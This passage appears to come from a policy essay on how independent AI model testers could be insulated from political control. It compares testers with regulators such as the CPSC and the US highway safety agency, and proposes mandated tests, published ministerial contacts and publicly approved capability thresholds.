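The usual argument is that a regulator takes money and freedom from people and a tester does not. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against strong agencies, offers the example of its client Leachco, a small Oklahoma company. According to the foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, the Consumer Product Safety Commission pursued Leachco for four years over a weak claim, lost before its own judge, then erased the ruling and dropped the case. The commissioners had for-cause protection at the time. A President who could dismiss them might have ended the case sooner, but might also never have heard about it.

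There is also a good case for insulating regulators more than testers. A regulator faces more pressure because its decisions cost more, and companies will not spend money on safety if they expect a waiver before the next election. By Gilardi's reasoning, governments should insulate regulators most where businesses must invest years ahead. AEI's *Responding to the erosion of independent regulation* argues that White House review can make policy more consistent across agencies but ties rules more closely to changing political priorities.

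British competition law offers a possible compromise by letting ministers publish general priorities but not decide individual cases. American law can no longer guarantee that politicians will stay out of individual cases, but Congress could still require the regulator to publish every contact with the White House about a named company, and to give written reasons whenever it overrules its staff and drops a case. Judges could use those records if a company claimed it was a political target.

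Some critics doubt that testing is neutral enough to deserve special treatment. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Separation of Powers* argues that politics is part of all policymaking, including the experts' part, and that even undisputed facts don't make the right policy obvious. Much of this applies to testers. Someone has to decide whether to examine Chinese or American models, whether to look for bias or for help with weapons, and how much help for a novice counts as serious. British ministers made a political choice when they dropped bias from AISI's remit, though they didn't change any test results.

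Testers and regulators are not always separate bodies either. ABC News points out that the US highway safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and also writes the safety standards. People can trust the results partly because the procedure is public and another laboratory can buy the same car and repeat the test.

The objection is a good reason to separate the choice of tests from the results. Elected politicians should decide which dangers matter, and the law should require the same tests for every model above a set capability, whatever country it comes from. Ministers could add a test in writing but not cancel one. A legislature is unlikely to foresee every danger, so the tester could spend perhaps a fifth of its budget on unlisted ones, if it published its reasons.

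The thresholds are the hardest part to divide this way because setting them takes both technical knowledge and a judgment about acceptable risk. The testers could propose each threshold and explain what it would mean in practice. A minister or Congress should then approve it publicly before anyone knows whose model will cross it first.
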